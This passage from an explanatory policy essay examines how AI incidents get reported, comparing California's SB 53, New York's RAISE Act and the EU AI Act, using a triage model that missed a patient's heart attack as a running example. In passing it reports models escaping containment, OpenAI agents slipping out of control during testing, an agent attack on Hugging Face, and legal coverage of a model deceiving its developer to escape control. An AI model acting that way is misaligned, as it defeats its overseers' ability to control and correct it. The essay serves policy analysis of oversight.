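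A company that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. A table of incidents by company at that time would have made those two look the most dangerous because they had been the most open. Meta later disclosed an incident of its own.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can give a developer evidence that no user would attach to a complaint, such as a death certificate or a doctor's testimony. It can also force the developer to search its own records, as the suits over Tumbler Ridge did. But it usually comes months or years after the harm, and a person with a minor injury may not be able to afford to sue.

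Courts and subpoenas can also reveal information that a developer has not published. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar events. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials had told the state attorney general's office that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

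The threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from writing down what went wrong. US aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential system, run by NASA, where pilots can report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have no comparable protection, and such protection would be hard to justify to the family of someone who had died.

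### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) to report critical safety incidents to the state (the legal reference site Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section). New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline, which survived last-minute negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York may accept federal rules as an alternative.

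| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027, with individual reports exempt from public records requests |
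| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Nothing yet, because the Act has not started |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days for a first report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
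| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2, 2027 | Serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread harm | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication |

Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, SB 315, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes in its comparison of the three states. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's March amendments to the Act brought some of its key definitions into line with California's.

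California's definition leaves out most of the harm that an AI model could do, including the woman's heart attack. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if somebody dies or gets hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis from the California State Assembly summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

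At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not supposed to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, because a small office could not investigate thousands of minor faults. But a threshold that excludes a break-in at another company also excludes near misses, and reports of those could help prevent a worse break-in.

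OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the governor's office published recommendations that included wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, so the existing threshold still applies.

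Developers and members of the public can send reports to California through a confidential portal. Cal OES's page about the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't give the number of reports so far, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the total is zero, outsiders won't know whether nothing serious happened, the reporting threshold was too high, or companies failed to report.

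### Do these duties help a developer see more?

SB 53 mostly requires a developer to report what it already knows. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and the reporting section doesn't require it to look for incidents. The developer learns only what it finds while preparing a report, though the government may learn a great deal from the report.

Developers may not learn what the public reports through the state's portal. If the injured woman's family wrote to the state, the state might learn something that the developer didn't know. But the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review reports from the public. The law allows it to send developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and contains no provision for telling a developer what a member of the public has reported.

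Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to go further by considering ways of finding serious incidents, such as checking news and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The code also suggests telling users and the companies that build on a model where to report a problem. A developer that did this properly would learn about harm that never appeared in its logs, although the hospital and the triage firm would still have to pass on the woman's case first.

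The EU's rules for high-risk systems would require the hospital to inform the triage firm. They list emergency triage as a high-risk use, and an organisation that uses such a system must immediately tell the system's provider about a serious incident. However, the EU's 2026 amendment postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, including this one, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices, have until August 2, 2028. Existing rules on medical devices may require a report in the meantime.

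Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the amendment's delay doesn't affect that duty. The AI Act therefore requires the model's developer to report but doesn't yet require the hospital to tell anyone.

A duty to report incidents can still help other developers if regulators pass on warnings. Anthropic's search of its test logs shows how useful a fast, detailed warning can be. A yearly summary without names or technical details would probably have come too late, and Anthropic might not have known from it what to search for.

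### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can use one good report to find other cases. If it still has the text of the woman's request, it can look for similar questions from the past month, change only the patient's sex in each and run them again. It would then know how often the model makes this error and which customers to warn. If the text is in a cloud host's logs, or if the triage firm has a zero data retention contract, the developer would need the host or the firm to run this test.

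An open-weight developer has no logs to compare with the report. It can run the same prompt on its own copy of the model, but if the fault came from the triage firm's fine-tuning, the developer needs the firm's weights and settings to find the cause. Either way, it can't count the other patients affected or withdraw the faulty copies, and it can usually warn users only by publishing a notice.

Incident reports matter more to open-weight developers because they may be the only evidence of what a private copy has done, but these developers are also less likely to receive them. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own servers has no account manager at the developer to call. SB 53 applies to frontier developers whether or not they publish their weights, but it only encourages them to report incidents with their less powerful models, which a hospital could run most easily.

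*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses placing duties on the companies and individuals who modify a model, including a duty to report incidents. Williams and colleagues point out that the original developer can't predict every modification, and that the people who make one may know too little about the original model to judge its risks. But there are so many of these people, from hobbyists to large corporations, that regulating them all could be impractical and discourage useful work. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, and add duties for those who modify models only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

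Such a duty on the triage firm would help the model's developer only if the firm also had to send the developer a copy of its report. The developer would then know about the woman's heart attack, but to work out how common such cases are, it would still need to know how many patients the model had rated. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models or offer them for download could regularly publish figures on downloads, queries or users. Those figures would still leave out patients rated by the model on hospitals' own servers.
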